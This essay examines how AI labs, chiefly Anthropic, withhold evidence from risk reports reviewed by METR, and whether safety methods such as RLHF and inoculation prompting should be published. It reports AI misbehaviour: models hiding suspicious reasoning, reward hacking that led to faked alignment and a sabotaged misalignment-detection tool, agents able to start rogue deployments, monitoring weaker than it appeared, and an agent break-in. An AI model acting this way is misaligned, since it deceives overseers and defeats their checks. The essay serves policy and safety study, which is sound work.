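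METR also uncovered a possible problem that Anthropic had not known about. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that this might not have been true. It revised parts of its report and later published more about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

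That fact was missing from the draft because Anthropic had not checked carefully enough, not because anyone had redacted it, and it came out because an outsider asked. METR published its list of questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It also tried to check the answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistency in that interview.

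Some of the operating record may not have existed in a form that Anthropic could share. Anthropic had argued in several places that it had found no worrying incidents, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and then show them to reviewers.

### Five redactions and two dozen questions

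In March, METR (2026) published its next two reviews, one of the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and one of a revision from early March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the February version, counts five redactions, each with its own footnote. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

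METR disagreed slightly with two of the labels. One of the four intellectual property cuts contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have described the public safety cut as protecting "operational security." Readers see only the label, so they may assume that an "intellectual property" cut hides a training method, when it might hide a commercial fact that no rival could copy. They may also assume that a "public safety" cut protects other people, when the company may partly be protecting its own systems.

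In all five cases, METR thought that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

Anthropic had left more revealing material out of the report entirely. METR asked it for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. The answers changed METR's views in both directions, and led it to drop three minor objections and downgrade a significant one. The significant objection concerned whether Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks, which reward a model for succeeding, might also reward it for seeking power. Anthropic had used a model to scan the tasks for such incentives, but told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. People had done a basic check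 that these unscanned tasks were no more worrying than the others, which METR found largely reassuring.

Anthropic had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

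Anthropic had also argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good behaviour was reassuring. METR had private information about changes in scale and training, and its own measurements were uncertain, so it concluded that the older model's behaviour could not offer strong assurance. During Anthropic's publication review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about these changes, so the sensitive information again concerned how one model differed from the next.

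METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its private answers out of the report. The five redactions are therefore a poor measure of how much Anthropic held back in total.

### Missing evidence without a redaction

METR had no specific redactions to judge in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In that section of its February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs that its own work was speeding up, and a staff survey. METR did not judge whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

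Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess Opus 4.6's autonomy, because the model had become too good for most of the company's autonomy tests to be informative. It asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

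Five of the 16 survey participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic should have reported 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR had further doubts after seeing the private copy of the survey, because staff learned from the title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a particular threshold, and a table of questions covered capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see.

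METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the section inadequate to support it. It agreed largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

The commercial and safety reasons for secrecy don't fit the survey very well, because reading the questions would not help a rival or a terrorist build a better model. Perhaps Anthropic thought the details too dull for a public report, or perhaps it did not want to draw attention to a weak survey. The second explanation fits less well with Anthropic's later decision to make no redactions to METR's review, which let METR publish much of the wording and the miscount. Whatever the reason, a sentence in the public report was wrong, and readers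 could discover the error only after an outsider had seen the private details.

### The report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is its only broad risk assessment so far that covers Anthropic's main rivals as well as Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

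METR could publish the report without the companies' approval, which it considered a real improvement. It did need each company's approval to include any non-public information about that company, which the company could redact or have METR present anonymously. Until a company had approved any of this information, it could leave the project silently. Four companies stayed, but readers would not know if another had left.

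METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. This assurance is weaker than the one in the footnotes of Anthropic's sabotage report, because METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant, which it called a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR also admitted that it needed good relationships with the companies and had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

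The assurance is also less informative because the conclusion is modest. Many different pieces of evidence could support METR's finding that agents plausibly had the means for a small rogue deployment, so losing any one of them might not matter much, though it would more easily have undermined a more precise estimate.

### Examples missing from the account of monitoring

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, much longer than the sabotage reports, and includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of models. The appendix covers automated monitors that review the models' work after the fact, tests of those monitors, checks on code, and important limitations.

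According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a classifier gap that it had missed for eleven months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such risk reports but had changed his mind, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He approved on the assumption that the company was not silently omitting the worst of them.

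METR tested part of that assumption. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version. They agreed that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on great confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

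Anthropic had published a long description of its monitoring method, but the examples from the system's operating record that lowered METR's opinion of it were private. This is the clearest sign in any of the reviews that withholding made a lab's safeguards look better than they were. Outsiders can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was than it appeared, because METR described the difference only in general terms.

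Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, which allowed METR to tell readers that the public evidence was too favourable. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their review, but this does not mean that the public had seen everything METR had. The review was also fairly lightweight. Its writers relied entirely on the internal report and did not have the deeper access that Anthropic was by then giving another METR team.

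### How quickly Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this deeper access in October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

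Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, progress could outpace the safeguards. The study began in August and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, with around fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

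METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

METR could share these broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed in a table the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in the table or at the relevant point in the text, though some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

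The evidence METR could discuss centres on benchmark scores. Anthropic combines results from many tests into a single index, its own version of one maintained by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

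The private evidence was much broader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. The list includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic let METR publish some of this, including scores for internal models. But Mowshowitz reports that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR could say that it had found no bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration, but readers could not examine how it had looked.

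Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. He thinks that argument fails when the scores Anthropic released for its internal models are included. This is direct evidence that unpublished results can matter, since publishing a few of them ruled out an interpretation that outsiders could reasonably have held.

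Mowshowitz also infers that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published evidence does. He may be right, since METR called the redacted evidence the most informative. But METR also said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The redacted evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

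Ajeya Cotra (2026) had argued a few weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that such uncertainty makes secrecy a bigger problem. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims about risk that others can verify. An auditor can check a company's cash balance and report that the number is right, but an evaluator has to use judgement to weigh ambiguous evidence about AI, and other experts cannot tell whether they would have judged differently unless they see that evidence.

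### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report's account of acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The press repeated this, as in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

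The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, and the company's view that the guess was probably too high offers some support for the wording. But a reader would have thought Anthropic was confident that the speed-up was below two, when it considered a speed-up above two plausible. That uncertainty could affect a judgement about risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing the uncertainty would probably not have helped a competitor much, because knowing that a speed-up might be slightly above two instead of slightly below it doesn't show how to achieve it.

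METR's November estimate does not necessarily contradict the August sentence, because Anthropic was describing how much AI had sped up its research. METR's headline figure compares the current rate of improvement with an earlier rate and includes causes other than AI. If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, its contribution could still be a little less than a doubling.

### Are the redactions growing?

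Comparing the reviews over time is misleading in several ways. It makes Anthropic seem to be growing more secretive, because the company made small cuts in 2025 that METR mostly considered unimportant, then removed most of the key evidence in November 2026.

One problem is that the subject changed from whether Opus 4 might sabotage its developer's work to how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic consistently withheld details of training and of the differences between its models. Apart from the estimate of effective compute, these details were peripheral to the first subject, but they are central to the second. An evaluator can say a lot about a model's behaviour without explaining how the company trained it, but can say much less about the speed of research without discussing what the researchers have achieved. The same secrecy rule could therefore produce a few small cuts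 in one document and very large ones in the other.

The documents also differ in who wrote them. In the early reviews, METR judged cuts to a report that Anthropic had written, after Anthropic had already decided what to include. In November, Anthropic cut METR's account of an eleven-week investigation. METR had far more private evidence to include, so Anthropic had more to remove. In March 2026, nobody counted the unpublished answers to METR's two dozen questions as redactions, and counting them would make the earlier total look larger. The public may well have learned more about Anthropic from the heavily redacted assessment than from the lightly redacted reports.

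Comparing the May and November 2026 reviews of Anthropic's R&D sections avoids some of these problems, because both cover the same risk in the company's regular reports. Private information mattered in both reviews, revealing the miscounted survey answer in May and, in November, doubts that Anthropic had left out of its public wording. So there is good evidence that unpublished information on this subject was important all year, but little evidence that Anthropic became steadily more secretive about it.

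The change of subject isn't the whole explanation, because the October review was also about misalignment, and there too the private version gave METR a worse impression of the safeguards. Part of the reason may be that newer models are more capable. In 2025 METR could tolerate gaps in the evidence about Opus 4's motives partly because the model could not do very much. As models improve, a company's case for safety has to rely more on how it trained them and how well it monitors them, which is the information labs are least willing to publish. If this is right, redactions will matter more even if labs withhold no more than they do now.

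### What this says about other labs

Most of this evidence is about Anthropic because Anthropic let METR review its risk reports and publish the findings. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have no comparable series of public reviews, so we can infer very little from the absence of large, documented redactions at those companies.

METR has published some information about what OpenAI withheld from its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. The published evaluation left out details of OpenAI's answers to a similar list of assumptions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of these redactions affected its conclusions. Similarly, in its first review of Anthropic, METR could publish the questions but not the answers. The GPT-5 evaluation covers only one model in 2025, before METR was asking how fast a lab's research was moving.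 METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but that inquiry covered only a single incident.

Other labs probably withhold the same kinds of information. Any lab's training details and progress estimates would be valuable to competitors, and any lab might prefer not to publish examples of its monitoring failing. But Anthropic's reports can't show how much other labs withhold, or how often the withheld information would change an outsider's conclusion. OpenAI might monitor its internal agents better or worse than Anthropic does, and METR deliberately avoided such comparisons in the one report that covered both companies.

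## Competition as a reason for withholding training methods

Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence from the November 2026 assessment because publishing it could speed up other AI developers. That reason is easy to accept for data about computing power and forecasts, but less so for safety research, because a company that worries about dangerous AI should want its rivals' models to be safe too.

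The labs' best argument for withholding training methods is that many safety methods also make models more useful. A model that follows instructions, reports its failures and doesn't cheat is safer, and customers will also pay more for it. If a lab explains how to train such a model, its rivals can sell a better product without paying for the research. A lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can add that helping them catch up would push every company to release models sooner, with less testing. Such a lab could withhold a safety method out of real concern for safety, but doing so would also protect its profits, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to the decision.

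Labs create some of the overlap between safety and usefulness through the projects they choose. An OpenAI employee wrote in a forum discussion that the company explicitly encourages safety work that also improves capabilities, and that colleagues are generally confused by the view that safety research should avoid improving them. A lab that chooses projects this way will have a commercial reason to keep more of its safety research private.

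### How human feedback became a product technique

RLHF is the usual historical example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 for goals that are hard to specify. People can usually say which of two backflips or two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. The researchers used about 900 such judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

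For a language model, the method has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, and training reduces the quantity

−log σ( *r(x, preferred answer)* − *r(x, rejected answer)* ),

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the reward model confidently scores the preferred answer higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn a high average value of

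*r(x, y)* − β × (how far the model has moved from its starting point).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that can change without limit may find strange answers that score well but that nobody would want.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a safety technique because it trained a system on what people preferred instead of on a crude substitute. It became a product technique because a model trained only on internet text is awkward to use. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. When OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. This was commercially valuable because a company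 pays for computing every time a model answers, and a much smaller model needs less of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, later that year.

Critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the commercial race. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argued in 2023 that the effect was smaller than it looks. He thought other developers would soon have found something similar, and that a delay would have led to a more sudden jump later. This disagreement can't be tested directly, but the history shows that competitors quickly adopt a published safety method when it also improves their products.

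### A fix for cheating on coding tests

Labs seem to have even more reason to keep a fix for reward hacking secret. Coding is one of the most valuable uses of AI, and a program that passes its tests only by cheating is worthless to a customer. A lab that could reliably stop its models from writing such programs would have a better coding agent to sell.

However, the commercial value depends on the kind of fix. One fix is to close the loopholes, so that a model can pass only by solving the problem. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, which covers Anthropic's research, noted that blocking every loophole is technically difficult. A large collection of cheat-proof training tasks would be expensive to build and very useful to a rival.

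Inoculation prompting takes much less work than fixing flawed training tasks, since it leaves the tasks alone and adds an instruction to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it in four settings where a model learned from examples that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. In one, the examples were programs that cheated on their tests, and the added instruction was something like "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". In another, the answers to maths problems always agreed with the user's guess, so a model could learn to flatter users as well as to do maths. Models trained with the added instructions picked up much less of the bad habit and kept most of the skill.

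Wichers and colleagues suggested that this works because a model that already cheats when told to has little left to learn from examples of cheating. They also found that the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training usually works best, although the relationship is noisy. This rule saves a developer from training a separate model to test each candidate instruction. They published the rule and the code, both of which could help a rival build a better coding model. Labs therefore sometimes publish this kind of research despite the commercial reason to hide it.

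### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The most direct evidence that competition affects publishing comes from Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former research scientists at the company in a report on its publishing rules. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 transformer paper, in which Google researchers described the design that rival chatbots later used.

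Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made its Gemini model look worse than others. These are separate worries, one about giving away methods and the other about reputation. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarised the outcome as a ban on papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, but a paper can show that Gemini performs badly on a test without revealing how Google built it.

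The researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The *Financial Times* reported that one blocked paper was about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and that DeepMind feared publishing it would seem hostile. A wish to avoid public fights between labs explains this decision better than competitive advantage does, because publishing the paper would have embarrassed a rival.

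Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalled that DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research ecosystem. A company could truthfully say this while delaying its most valuable papers.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a startup that builds AI for scientific research, feared a much broader loss than the scientists described. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she said it was hard to imagine DeepMind now releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily. However, the reported embargo applied to generative AI, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.

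The reports also don't show how many *safety* papers the rules delayed. By the Future of Life Institute's count, Google DeepMind released fewer safety publications in 2025, then released them at a faster rate in early 2026. A six-month embargo could cause this pattern by pushing some papers into the following year, but the numbers are so small that it could also be ordinary variation.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, later confirmed the general motive. In January 2026 he told Albergotti that commercial pressure meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). In August he gave up day-to-day control of the lab and became its chairman, and the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over operations. Nolan described the rules again that month and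 reported no relaxation of them.

DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have led some researchers to leave. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, and the company's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to do research. The evidence for this is weak, and current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they go public.

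A newer dispute concerns what staff may say rather than which papers they may publish. In November, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that frustration was growing at DeepMind's London offices over legally binding restrictions on speech. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) described the disputed contract clauses as a lifelong ban on criticism. Google replied that it does not hold former employees to the clause and that new recruits now sign different contracts. Researchers still want it to amend the older contracts.

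### Claude's constitution: a public text and a private use

Even a lab that withholds its training methods can publish a good deal about them. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. In the 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic wrote that the document plays a "crucial role" in training and is the final authority on its vision for Claude. It released the whole text under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking.

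A rival could copy Claude's constitution, replace Claude's name and try to train its own model to match it. The rival would also have a rough idea of how to begin, because Anthropic said when it announced the new constitution that Claude uses it to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* later gave the procedure for producing one such set of conversations.

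The rival would still not know how much of each kind of material Anthropic uses, at which stages of training, or how the company balances this material against rewards for finishing a coding task. These choices could matter a great deal, since a model may learn to describe its values well in conversation and then ignore them when it is working with tools. An outsider also can't assume that every Anthropic model is meant to match the constitution, because Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and said that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

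Claude's constitution was no longer much of a secret when Anthropic published it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss, an outside user, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own values in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic published the official version, which is more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. The leak can't be the only reason for publishing it, because Anthropic had already released a shorter constitution in 2023. But the leak suggests that a lab will struggle to hide a text that its model has almost memorized. A user can't extract the proportions of a training mixture in the same way, because the model never had to learn them.

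### The reward-hacking study: what others could reproduce

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking is a better test of what a rival can learn from a published method, because several outside teams have tried to repeat it. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder reported that the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

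This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. After RLHF, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming. Inoculation prompting, in which researchers told the model that it could cheat, worked much better and greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made it worse. Anthropic said that it already used inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop against undetected cheating.

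Anthropic published the idea and the results, and said that the idea was part of its production recipe. It did not release Claude or the rest of the recipe. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) described how this affected their team at the UK's AI Security Institute. They wanted to study how cheating leads to wider misalignment, but they didn't know the details of Anthropic's post-training or its training tasks, and had no access to Claude's internals. They couldn't tell whether the result held for other models, and this blocked their follow-up work.

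So they rebuilt the experiment with four open models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and programming problems with deliberate loopholes. The models cheated consistently, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. When the prompt described the loopholes, the worst runs averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% misaligned responses across the tests. A model that instead learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents framed an innocent colleague in 65% of attempts at one test, but averaged 12.8% misaligned responses across all the tests.

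Golechha and colleagues' results for inoculation prompting were also unclear. They tried six versions of the prompt on the smallest model, and two of the tests showed the most misalignment when the prompt *included* an inoculation. They ran the training only once for each version, which is very little evidence. They also used a penalty on movement away from the starting model (the β in the formula for RLHF), and their later experiments suggested that removing this penalty would produce more misalignment to study.

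Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success. They trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. They trained the model five times for each condition and reused the wording of Anthropic's inoculation prompts. Without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general. Inoculated models still cheated in training, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

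This is good evidence that the published idea can work outside Anthropic, although Jose had already worked on one of the first papers about the technique, *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). That paper has the same main title as the one by Wichers and colleagues.

Jose and Stastny also tried another way to get the same protection. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but it became more misaligned than usual once it learned to cheat. A rival that understood the general principle but applied it the wrong way could therefore end up with a worse model.

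A rival can reproduce the instruction, the general training set-up and, on at least one open model, the protective effect. It can't reproduce Anthropic's original result on Claude, learn which of Claude's training tasks carry the instruction, or obtain the production tasks themselves, which might be worth more than the technique. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the instruction kept cheating from spreading into worse behaviour but did not stop the cheating in training, so a rival that copied this use of it would get a safer model, but not necessarily one that programs better. Good tasks could improve the programming directly. The competitive explanation would predict Anthropic's decision to keep these expensive, commercially useful tasks while releasing a cheap technique that is mainly useful for safety.

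The missing details matter more to people checking Claude than to its competitors. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that standard tests can miss a problem left by inoculation prompting: their models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Even some innocent prompts, and prompts that meant the opposite of the instruction, triggered the misbehavior. The effect was weaker but still present when the model learned from its own outputs or when the training examples included reasoning.

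Whether this affects Claude depends on how Anthropic trains it. Dubiński and colleagues thought Anthropic's production training probably has both of these protective features, and they chose some experiments to match it as closely as they could. But they had to use supervised training, in which a model copies examples, whereas Anthropic uses reinforcement learning. A rival doesn't need to settle this question, because it can test its own model under its own training.

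### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI published a comparable method, deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to think about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI first gave a model requests along with the relevant rules and had it write out its reasoning and answers. A judge model, also given the rules, scored the results, and OpenAI kept the good ones. It then trained the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model had to learn to recall them. Finally, OpenAI used the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. At this stage, OpenAI did not show the judge the model's private reasoning, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach a model to hide bad intentions.

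OpenAI reported that the method made its models better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. It published the method even though the second improvement has obvious commercial value.

A competitor with its own reasoning model could follow these steps. It could write its own rules or borrow from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public counterpart to Claude's constitution. It would lack OpenAI's training requests, judge, complete internal rules and underlying reasoning model. The reasoning model was the most valuable of these in December 2024, because OpenAI had not explained how to train one. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model and described how it had trained it. Many more developers could then use the safety method, and OpenAI's secrecy about reasoning models had delayed them only briefly.

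OpenAI has more recently described how it improved a model that works on long tasks. After incidents during internal use, it paused the model's deployment, built tests from the failures it had seen, and made the model less likely to take unwanted actions without permission. Better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Another lab could easily copy the idea of turning failures into tests, but it would first have to collect its own examples of failures.

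OpenAI's documents for particular models devote little space to training methods. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) fits its introduction, its section on data and training, and the start of its safety results on one page.

### The "safety hoarding" criticism

Some critics call it "safety hoarding" when a lab delays or withholds important safety research for commercial gain. They accept that there are good reasons to keep some dangerous findings private, and that most safety work probably goes unpublished because papers take time to write. But they worry that a company might save a safety method until the public cares more about the issue, or use it to win customers who want a reliable model. The company might also hope that regulators will require a method that only it knows how to use.

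Critics expect that withholding training methods will lead separate teams to spend time and computing power solving the same problem, and other labs to train more powerful models without the best available safety methods. The second harm is more serious, because a good safety method that one company keeps private won't protect anyone from a dangerous model that a careless company builds without it.

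Golechha and colleagues, a government team, had to duplicate an Anthropic experiment before they could start the research they wanted to do. The work was still useful, because they learned that Anthropic's result did not appear consistently in other models and that, in some runs, the models cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Science needs some repetition, and another team working with different models can find things the first team missed. But secrecy makes this repetition slower and less informative, because outsiders can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or from a missing detail of the method.

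There is little direct evidence that AI labs withhold safety research for competitive reasons. The DeepMind scientists described delays for commercial reasons, but mostly for AI research in general. A senior Anthropic researcher told one critic in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A private remark about a policy can't establish how the company decides in difficult cases. There is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

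The labs' defenders can also say that the market already rewards openness. A company that publishes good safety research gains a reputation for it, and if it waits too long, a rival may publish the same idea first. These incentives are strongest when the research is impressive and easy to explain. They are weak for the details of how a production model is trained, because publishing those earns less recognition and reveals more to competitors.

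Customers also probably wouldn't pay for the safety that matters most. A business has good reason to prefer a model that won't delete its files, but much less reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, because everyone else shares the benefit. Competition may therefore encourage labs to develop reliable products without encouraging them to share, or even develop, protections against rarer and more serious dangers.

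Pressure to publish could also backfire. A lab that expects to have to release anything it calls safety research may label more of its work as capabilities research or fund less safety work. Private sharing between labs might avoid some of this, but the public would learn nothing from it.

### Would publication make rivals safer or faster?

The disagreement is about whether publishing a method makes other labs' models safer by more than it speeds up their development. The answer depends on whether rivals would use the method, how large both effects would be, and how soon rivals would have found the method on their own. If a rival was a month away from the same discovery, even a large speed-up might matter little, but the safety benefit of publishing would also last only a month.

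No one has measured all of this for any method. The evidence on adoption is mixed. RLHF spread throughout the industry, but it had an enormous commercial advantage. The methods rivals most want to adopt may also be the ones that speed them up most. A method that improves only safety is less risky to publish, but a careless rival may ignore it.

Inoculation prompting could avoid this problem because it consists mainly of adding a sentence to training prompts, which even a company with a weak interest in safety might do. Wichers and colleagues found that it left useful skills largely intact, which suggests that a rival would lose little by adopting it. But in some cases their models became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and the hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found could give a developer false confidence. Researchers published these problems along with the technique,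 which gave rivals a chance to avoid them.

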